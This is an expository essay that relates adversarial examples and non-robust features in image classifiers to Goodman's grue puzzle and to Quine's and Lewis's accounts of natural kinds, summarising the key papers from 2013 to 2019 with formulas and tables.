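# Adversarial examples and non-robust features as evidence that neural networks judge similarity differently from people

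## Natural properties, similarity and image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, while people see no relevant change. For example, an altered photograph of a dog looks the same to people, but the network now classifies it as a cat. Researchers reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and much of the early work treated it as a defect to repair. But experiments in 2019 suggested that some of these invisible changes contain patterns that help predict the class of photographs the network has never processed. A network that responds to such patterns would be responding to something like evidence that people do not use.

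If that is right, networks and people may sort the same pictures by different properties, which raises the question of whether one way of sorting is correct. Engineers can make a network less sensitive to small changes through adversarial training, which means training it on the worst altered version of each image that an attack can find. Experiments can test whether this also brings the network's sorting closer to ours. What any of this would mean for the idea of a "natural" way of sorting is a philosophical question, and philosophers have argued about a closely related one, using emeralds as the example, since the 1950s.

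### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman set the emerald puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. We conclude that all emeralds are green, including the ones still in the ground. Now pick a future date $t$ and define a new word. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. (No emerald has to change colour for this to work.)

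Every emerald in our collection is green and was examined before $t$, so every one is also grue. Each is therefore a positive instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The second generalization implies that emeralds dug up after $t$ will be blue, not green. Nobody believes that, but it is hard to explain why not, since both generalizations rest on the same evidence and the same step from "all observed" to "all".

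Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (examined before $t$ and blue, or not examined before $t$ and green) would have to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not examined before $t$ and bleen". Each vocabulary defines the other with a formula of the same form, so we can't use the form to decide which vocabulary to trust.

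Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about new cases. Green is projectible and grue is not, and the puzzle shows that logic alone doesn't settle which predicates are projectible. He proposed that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make predictions, while nobody has used "grue" that way. This makes projectibility a fact about the history of our language, and leaves open why people came to use "green" rather than "grue".

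The puzzle applies to any learning from examples, not just to colour words. Any finite set of examples fits many rules that classify those examples the same way but differ on the next one. A child who learns "dog" from twenty dogs faces this problem, as does a program that learns it from a thousand photographs. In both cases, something other than the examples must determine which rule is learned.

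### Quine's answer: an inherited sense of similarity

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we pick the rule using an "innate flair that we have for natural kinds". He reached this view through a second puzzle, from Carl Hempel. A black raven tends to confirm the law that all ravens are black. That law is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is a non-black non-raven, ought to confirm it too. It plainly doesn't, or not in any way we care about. Quine's explanation was that "raven" and "black" are projectible while their complements need not be, so "non-raven" has the same defect as "grue".

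He thought they lack similarity among their members. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one and a blue one do, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. But similarity is hard to define. We can't measure it by counting shared properties if any set of things counts as a property, because every pair of objects then shares the same number. In a universe of $n$ objects, any two of them belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ sets. With four objects, say two emeralds, a shoe and a cloud, the emeralds share 4 of the 16 possible sets, and so do an emerald and the shoe. To make the emeralds more alike, we would have to say which sets count as properties, and that is what we wanted to use similarity to decide.

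Quine thought that animals bring a sense of similarity to learning. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, though nothing in the single rewarded trial determines this. The animal must already have what he called a "prior spacing of qualities". Without one, all stimuli would be equally alike, and no creature could form a habit.

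Quine thought natural selection explains why our inherited spacing of qualities fits the world well enough for emeralds to keep turning out green. Animals whose inductions go badly wrong leave fewer descendants. He also thought that the spacing develops as a person grows up, and that science replaces parts of it with its own standards. For example, an untrained person judges a marsupial mouse to be more like an ordinary mouse than a kangaroo, but a zoologist judges it to be more like the kangaroo.

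### Lewis's answer: properties that are natural anyway

David Lewis, another American philosopher, argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that some properties are natural whatever anyone thinks about them. The perfectly natural ones are those that fundamental physics tries to list, such as mass and charge. All other properties are natural to a degree, which Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, measures by the length of a property's shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural ones. A toy version counts the logical connectives in that definition, with a higher count meaning a less natural property. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, then the property of having both scores 1, because its definition contains one "and".

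This blocks Goodman's symmetry. The grue-speakers may start from "grue" if they like, but the score doesn't depend on where they start. The definitions begin from the physics of the world, and from there, Lewis held, the road to green is shorter than the road to grue. (Nobody has written out either definition, so to some extent he was arguing on credit.)

Lewis used naturalness for many purposes, and the most relevant here is explaining meaning. What makes "green" mean green, when everything we have said so far fits grue equally well? The same problem arises for whole languages. We can take any sensible interpretation of a language, shuffle all the objects in the universe, and reinterpret each predicate through the shuffle, so that the French "est blanche" applies to a thing just when its counterpart under the shuffle is white. If we reinterpret the names to match, every sentence keeps its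 truth value. If getting the truth values right were the only constraint on meaning, our words could refer to practically anything.

Lewis's solution was that reference depends partly on what speakers do and partly on the "eligibility of the referent", meaning its naturalness. Later writers call this idea reference magnetism, because natural properties attract words. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers gives the example of "gold", which refers to the element rather than the mixed kind gold-or-fool's-gold, partly because the element is more natural. Naturalness can also outweigh some mismatch between a referent and what speakers say about it. Williams points out that we say people before Einstein had false beliefs about simultaneity, not true beliefs about some contrived relation.

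Lewis's readers dispute how direct this pull was meant to be. Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that for Lewis it is indirect. Naturalness constrains what it is reasonable to believe. Because we interpret people charitably, as having reasonable beliefs, it also constrains what we may take them to think, and what they think settles what their words mean. Weatherson also argues that Lewis conflated two kinds of naturalness. A property is natural in the metaphysical sense if it makes for objective resemblance and figures in the laws of nature. It is natural in the epistemic sense if a person may rationally project it without first having evidence that it is projectible. Colours are easy to project but make for little objective resemblance. Being an electron is as metaphysically natural as properties get, but someone who didn't know that would have no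 special licence to generalize from one electron to the next. The categories in collections of photographs, such as "dog" and "cup", seem much more like colours than electrons. If Weatherson is right, we can expect them to have the epistemic kind of naturalness.

### World or creature

Quine and Lewis agree that green is more natural than grue, but there is still disagreement about why. On Lewis's account, green would be more natural even if no creature had ever sorted by it. On an account that relies only on Quine's spacing of qualities, green is natural for animals with a certain ancestry. A creature with a different spacing would have different natural properties, and its words would mean whatever was natural for it.

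On the more familiar view, the world decides which groupings are natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Realists, as described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, argue that categories like "water" and "dog" support good inductions because they track real similarities. But according to the same article, the categories that mattered in our evolutionary history do not always appear in mature science, so an innate category may have a lower standing than a scientific one.

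Quine doesn't fit neatly on either side. If natural selection shaped our sense of similarity to fit the world, then how similar things seem to us depends on our own makeup, but that makeup fits the world because the world helped shape it. Hubálek (2025) makes this point in a note about natural selection that opens the first part of an essay on Quine: "Dissolves realism and idealism into each other."

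There are also intermediate positions on meaning. Chalmers distinguishes a strong reference magnetism, on which naturalness fixes reference regardless of what speakers believe, from a weak one, on which it matters only because speakers themselves take gold, for example, to be a relatively natural kind of stuff. He prefers the weak version, and his objections to the strong one bear on what a network's labels could mean. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, drops the metaphysics and identifies the naturalness of a kind with its degree of projectibility. If you learn that something is a tiger, you can predict its diet, its shape and roughly how fast it runs, whereas learning that someone discovered it on a Tuesday lets you predict almost nothing. Most categories fall somewhere in between, including arbitrary ones like "things heavier than my head". On this view naturalness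 is largely testable, and an image pattern that people can't see might turn out to be quite natural.

People are poor subjects for deciding any of this, because they all have much the same eyes and the same ancestors. A learner with a different history would be more informative, but for a long time computer science didn't supply one. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), in a file under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, put Quine's problem among those that AI must evade rather than solve. Programmers can evade it by writing predicates such as "raven" and "black" by hand, but a system that learns from raw pixels isn't given any predicates.

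### How an image classifier works

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three colour values per pixel, so the list has 150,528 entries. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing every negative value with zero. This produces a new list of numbers for the next layer.

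Near the end of the series stands a much shorter list, the internal vector. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, it has 2,048 entries. Call it $z$. The last layer turns $z$ into one score per class,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of 2,048 weights belonging to class $k$ and $b_k$ is a single number. Multiply the entries of $z$ by the matching weights, add everything up, and you have the score for "dog"; do the same with other weights for "cat". The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

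The weights start out random. During training, the computer runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that raises the score of the correct class relative to the others. Training on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, takes many passes through about 1.3 million photographs. The procedure includes no instructions about ears or fur. The network learns to use patterns that raise the correct score, whether or not a person could see them or has a word for them. The technical literature therefore uses "feature" broadly, for any function from an input to a number that may help to predict the label.

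A classifier of this sort has a similarity structure, a pattern of which things it treats as more alike than others, in two senses. One is distance, where two images are similar to the degree that their internal vectors lie close together. The other is grouping, where two images are alike if they get the same label. Saying that a network "treats" two images as alike is shorthand for one of these mathematical facts and doesn't imply that the network has an opinion.

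A network can put an image in the same class as a distant image and in a different class from a nearby one. Suppose a toy network represents each image as a vector containing a cat score and a dog score, and assigns the class with the higher score. Image A has the vector (5.1, 5.0) and image B has (5.0, 5.1), so the network classifies A as a cat and B as a dog, although they lie only 0.14 apart. Image C has the vector (9, 1) and is also classified as a cat, although it lies about 5.6 from A, roughly forty times as far as B does.

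Distances between a network's internal vectors also depend on choices that don't affect how it groups images. Stretching all the vectors along some direction and shrinking the last layer's weights to compensate changes the distances but leaves every score the same. A researcher who compares these distances with human judgments therefore has to pick a layer and a way of measuring, and the result may depend on these choices. In the corresponding experiments, people judge which of two pictures is more like a third (distance) or say what a picture shows (grouping).

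### The argument in six steps

The route from altered photographs to a conclusion about natural properties goes like this:

1. A change that people cannot see flips the label a network gives to an image.
2. The flip comes from a property the network uses, and not from a fault of that one network.
3. The property predicts the class in new natural images, ones that nobody has altered.
4. People do not use the property.
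5. So the network treats different things as alike, and different properties are natural for it.
6. So naturalness is relative to the classifier.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical. The flip in step 1 is easy to demonstrate, though whether people "cannot see" the change depends partly on how long and how closely they look. If step 2 is right, the same changes should fool separately trained networks. That result would rule out a quirk of one network but not a fault they all share. Step 3 requires a test on unaltered images, and even a pattern that passes might be a by-product of how the images were made or processed, a possibility the philosopher Cameron Buckner has explored by drawing on Goodman and Quine.

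Step 4 needs experiments on people, and it is ambiguous in a way that affects what follows. People might fail to use a property because it isn't part of their standard of similarity, or because their eyes can't detect it. Bats, for example, have evidence we lack because they hear sounds that we can't, but this doesn't obviously show that they would disagree with us about which sounds are alike if we could hear them all.

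Step 5 is partly empirical and partly philosophical. We can measure whether a network's distances and groupings differ from ours. But calling the properties behind the difference "natural for" the network assumes that whatever properties a learner generalizes by, in the way we generalize by green, are natural for that learner. Adversarial training bears on this step because, if it brings both distances and groupings near to ours, the difference would seem to come from how engineers trained the earlier networks and not from anything inherent to networks.

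Step 6 is entirely philosophical. Someone who thinks naturalness depends on how a creature spaces qualities can move easily from step 5 to step 6. A follower of Lewis can accept everything up to the measurements in step 5 and still reject step 6, because a learner may project unnatural properties, even successfully. On this view, if two classifiers sort the same things differently, at least one of them fails to match the natural properties.

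## The discovery of adversarial examples, 2013 to 2018

Attacks on machine-learning systems are older than the term "adversarial example". In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work on them to 2004 and complain that researchers on deep networks later rediscovered much of what the earlier field knew. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made the subject famous. It gave the first evidence for steps 1 and 2 of the argument, that an invisible change can flip a deep network's label and that the same change often misleads other networks.

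### The smallest change that flips a label

They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network output $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

Here $f(x+r)$ is the network's label for the altered image, and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The length $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they instead minimized the sum of the size of $r$ and a penalty that is high when the network's score for $l$ is low. They adjusted the balance between the two terms until they found a small change that made the network label the image $l$.

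*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) tested small image changes, chosen to cause misclassification, on several kinds of network. These included linear classifiers and small networks for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits; AlexNet, the 60-million-weight ImageNet classifier from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*; and a network with about a billion weights that had learned from YouTube images. The method worked for every image tried on every network. For AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the network classified every altered photograph in one set as "ostrich".

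Random changes reduce accuracy much less than adversarial ones. With so much random noise added to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested whether the changes exploit the quirks of one network by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training separate networks on each. The smallest changes that fooled a network from one half raised the error of a network from the other half to only 5–8%, compared with 2–3% for random noise of the same size. Enlarging the changes by about 40% raised the error to 22–50%, while random noise of that size still caused less than 3%. So the direction of a change seems to carry over between networks better than its exact size does. The shared weakness can't come from the particular training images,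 because the two halves had none in common, but it could come from something that all MNIST digits share or from the way people train networks.

Szegedy and colleagues didn't claim to understand the cause. They suggested that adversarial examples might occupy tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, much as a rational number lies near every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch a small change. Multiplying the eight limits gives a factor of nearly 800,000, but real changes may be stretched far less. They admitted that this calculation doesn't explain why the changes transfer.

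### Many tiny changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that no pockets are needed to explain adversarial examples. A linear classifier computes its score, $w \cdot x$, directly from the pixels, with one weight for each pixel value. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the image changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If each value may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the score rises most when we add $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. With $n$ pixel values and an average weight size of $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

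For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528. Let the average weight size be 0.01 and let each value change by 0.004, about one step on the 256-level scale on which computers usually store colour. Each input then shifts the score by only 0.00004, but all of them together shift it by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.004 \approx 6.0.$$

If we choose the signs at random, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388 here, so the total is roughly $388 \times 0.00004 \approx 0.016$. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but one shifts the score by 6, nearly 400 times as much as the other. In the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, a shift of 6 multiplies the odds of one class against another by about 400.

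Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. They therefore treated the network as if it were linear near the image:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

$J$ is the loss, a number that is high when the network with weights $\theta$ does badly on the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose. The formula, known as the *fast gradient sign method*, keeps only the signs in that list and moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. It takes one calculation instead of a search. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST it made one network misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. (People can see a change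 that large, but they can still read the digits easily.)

The linear account also gives a reason for transfer. If a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point it reaches, and different networks learn similar weights from the same task, then one perturbation should mislead many of them in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with perturbations made against a deep network. When that network and a simple linear classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A much less linear type of classifier matched the deep network's wrong digit in 54.3% of the cases where both made a mistake.

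However, being linear isn't enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the boundary between the classes must also be tilted and lie close to the data. Suppose natural images don't vary in some direction $u$, so that $u \cdot x = 0$ for all of them. We can then replace the weights $w$ with $w + ku$, for any number $k$, without changing any natural image's score. But a small step along $u$ now changes the score, and a larger $k$ makes the change larger. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates this with classifiers that separate 3s from 7s equally well on natural digits but become more vulnerable as $k$ grows. Much like green and grue, these classifiers agree on every case in the evidence and differ on cases outside it.

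There is also evidence that networks are not linear near an image. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an image and its fast-gradient-sign version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and the network is more non-linear along the path to the adversarial image than in a random direction. The argument that small changes add up still holds, since it only requires their effects to point mostly the same way. But it doesn't explain why networks are so sensitive in these particular directions, or whether the patterns there have anything to do with the classes.

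### Unrecognizable images and the facade

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for images that a network labels with confidence although people can't recognize anything in them, rather than altering an image slightly to change its label. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random images, alters them at random, and keeps whichever ones raise the network's confidence in some class. One version changed individual pixels, and another changed a small formula that drew the image, a method that tends to produce regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes.

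For MNIST, both versions soon produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, pixel-by-pixel evolution reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, while the regular patterns reached 88.11%, about the same as the network's confidence on natural photographs.

Some of these patterns make sense once you know the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has orange and the blue of water. Deleting some of the repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence a little, so the network seems to have treated extra copies of a part as extra evidence. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn local parts rather than the overall structure of an object. They thought this was partly because a classifier only has to tell the classes apart. It can do that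 using a pattern that is common in baseballs and rare elsewhere, without estimating whether the whole image is a plausible photograph. In these images, at least, people could see the cues but wouldn't have considered them enough to identify the object.

In the first interpretation of these results, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers had not learned "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels and had instead built a "Potemkin village", a facade that works only on natural data. Computer-vision researchers had been using the distance between a network's internal vectors to approximate how different two images look to people. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this approximation can't be right in general if two images that look identical get completely different classes.

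A set of slides for a statistics reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, goes further and infers that "human perceptual feature space is very different from the network's feature space", which is close to step 5 of the argument. The slides also suggest that the network may be "doing exactly what it's designed to do". Its millions of training images are sparse in a space with so many dimensions, and it can perform well on similar images without behaving smoothly in the gaps between them. If so, it is a bit unfair to call the network's knowledge a facade, since nobody trained it on inputs in those gaps.

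### Training on the worst case

The obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues added fast-gradient-sign examples to the training of an MNIST network, recomputing them as the weights changed, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped. But a network that learns to resist a one-step attack like the fast-gradient-sign method can remain vulnerable to a more thorough attack.

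Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ as high as possible, where $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. This limit is the perturbation budget. The outer part chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible, on average over the images. To approximate the inner part they used an attack called *projected gradient descent*, which works as follows:

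1. Start from a random image within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values of the current image.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, move it back to the limit. (This is the "projection".)
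5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, using the original correct label, and repeats the process for the next image.

For colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, they used a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and seven steps of size 2. A pixel value of 100 can therefore change to anything from 92 to 108. If the random start is 95 and the gradient always points upward, six steps bring the value to 107. The seventh would bring it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108.

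The multi-step attack isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss was almost the same each time. They concluded that other attacks that rely on gradients are unlikely to do much better, but they couldn't rule out rare, worse perturbations. Training against the one-step attack instead failed at large perturbation budgets, because the networks adapted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Network size also mattered, since a small network that could learn the ordinary task sometimes gave every image the same label when trained against the multi-step attack.

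The standard measure of success is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a strong attack within the budget. It depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of unaltered images right, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% after twenty. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, which a better attack may lower.

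Adversarial training also builds a human judgment of similarity into the network. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity", and training on that set trains the network to treat an image and its perturbed versions as the same kind of thing. In Quine's terms, the engineer supplies a small part of the spacing of qualities that the network lacked. That part is crude, because a limit on the change to each pixel doesn't cover slight rotations, which people also disregard.

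### One reliable cue and many weak ones

Robustness seemed to come at a price. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. On one of their fitted curves, going from 60% to 80% accuracy cuts the size of the perturbation needed to about a third. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found a similar cost when they trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially:

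| Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images, ordinary training | Accuracy on unaltered images, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy. "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports no loss on MNIST when the perturbations were small, and with few training images adversarial training could even raise accuracy. But the loss on larger datasets was consistent enough to need an explanation, and the paper presents a simplified classification problem in which it is unavoidable.

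In this world each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong cue, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also $d$ weak cues, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, the sign of any one weak cue matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. For high accuracy, a classifier should use the average and can ignore the strong cue.

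An attacker who can shift every input by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak cue, which moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average of the weak cues then points to the wrong label about 99.9% of the time, even though each shift is tiny compared with the cue's natural variation. The strong cue is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only the strong cue is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

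No classifier can combine the accuracy of the weak cues with the robustness of the strong one. Suppose one example has label $+1$ and a correct strong cue, and the attack has made its weak cues point to $-1$. Suppose another is unaltered and has label $-1$ and a wrong strong cue. In both, the strong cue points to $+1$ and the weak cues to $-1$, with the same probabilities. A classifier cannot tell them apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Unaltered examples with a wrong strong cue make up 5% of ordinary inputs, while attacked examples with a correct one make up 95% of attacked inputs. Each percentage point of accuracy that a classifier gains by following the weak cues therefore lowers its robust accuracy by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues proved this as a general limit, under which a classifier with 99% accuracy in this setup has at most 19% robust accuracy,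 and one with 96% has at most 76%.

More data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the distribution the data come from. The weak cues are real patterns that predict the label on new examples. Pooled, they predict it better than the strong cue does, and they fail only when someone deliberately alters the input. Adversarial examples also transfer between classifiers, because any classifier that learns this task well will rely on the weak cues, so the same shift will mislead all of them.

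Accuracy and robustness may not conflict for photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the classes in real image datasets are separated, and proved that a classifier whose output changes slowly around each image should therefore be able to combine accuracy with robustness. They attributed the tradeoff seen in practice to training methods, which either fail to produce such classifiers or produce ones that generalize poorly. But their proof shows only that such classifiers can exist, and a network might still reach its accuracy through weak cues even if a robust alternative is available.

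Tsipras and colleagues made this last point themselves. They also noted that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, and guessed that this could be because the networks rely on brittle features that people don't respond to. If so, some adversarial perturbations would reflect real evidence that people miss, but in 2018 this was still a conjecture based on a toy model and some drops in accuracy.

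## The 2019 experiments on non-robust features

Much of the MIT group behind Tsipras and colleagues' conjecture tested it on real photographs the following year. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are sensitive to patterns that do predict the class, even in photographs outside the training set. On this view, attackers alter genuine evidence that happens to be easy to alter, rather than exploiting a malfunction. The paper supports this with a small mathematical model and two experiments, which rebuild a set of training photographs to control which patterns go with which labels.

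### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" in the broad sense, for any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is. Multiplying a function by a thousand would make it look stronger without making it more informative, so they shift and scale every feature until its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = 1.$$

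Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label. More exactly, it is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho.$$

Because of the scaling, this average can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the feature always equals the label. It is 0 for a feature unrelated to the label. If it is negative, $-f$ is useful instead.

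Now let an adversary alter each image by any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$, for instance all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. The feature is *robustly useful* if it still tends to agree with the label after the worst of these changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

The symbol "inf" means the lowest value the adversary can reach. A *useful, non-robust feature* has a usefulness clearly above zero on ordinary images, but the adversary can push this average below zero, making the feature point to the wrong class.

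For example, a single input value, measured from its overall average, might have a mean of $+0.02$ in the positive class and $-0.02$ in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each class. Its total variance is $0.02^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.0008$, so its overall standard deviation is about 0.0283. Dividing the value by 0.0283 gives a feature with unit variance and a usefulness of $0.02/0.0283 \approx 0.71$. An adversary that can change the value by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314, can move the mean of the positive class from $+0.02$ to $-0.0114$ and the mean of the negative class from $-0.02$ to $+0.0114$. The usefulness then falls to $-0.0114/0.0283 \approx -0.40$. If the values follow a bell curve within each class, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only their sign drops from 84% to about 28%.

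With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the same feature keeps a usefulness of about 0.15, so it counts as robust. It becomes non-robust once the budget exceeds 0.02, or about 5/255. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the stated budget.

The definitions also fit the toy example of Tsipras and colleagues. The average of their 10,000 weak cues has a usefulness of 0.95, while the strong cue has 0.90. A shift of 0.06 lowers the usefulness of the average to $-0.95$, but that of the strong cue only to 0.84.

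Ordinary training does not reward robust features over others, because using any feature that agrees with the label lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". This seems a bit too strong, since a network's architecture also affects which features it can learn easily. A few months later, replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conceded that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that cause adversarial examples. In Quine's terms, a network would then have a prior spacing of qualities too, and its designers would have chosen part of it without knowing.

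### A training set with fewer non-robust features

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training photographs should make an ordinarily trained network robust. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50. The procedure was:

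1. Train a network adversarially. Call the part that turns an image into the internal vector $g$.
2. Take a training image $x$, say a dog, and a second training image $x_0$ picked at random, say a truck.
3. Starting from the truck, change the pixel values step by step so that the internal vector comes as close as possible to the dog's, which means minimizing $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ over images $x_r$.
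4. Store the result with the label "dog", and repeat for every training image.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test photographs.

The features that the robust network uses now have nearly the same values as in the dog, and all other features should still have the values they had in the truck. Because the truck was chosen without regard to the label "dog", these other features don't predict the labels in the new set, so a network gains nothing from learning them. This assumes that step 3 leaves the other features unchanged, which nobody can guarantee. Ilyas and colleagues call the new set the robust dataset.

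As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The resulting images mostly look like their random starting images, so a picture of a truck might be labeled "dog".

They measured the budget by the length of the change, $\|\delta\|_2$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a length of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The accuracies on the original test photographs were:

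| Training method and training images | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a network that withstands many attacks, even though the training included no adversarial examples. So whether ordinary training produces a vulnerable network depends at least partly on the data. The team got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the filter network, which rules out the possibility that the images simply encode the filter's weights.

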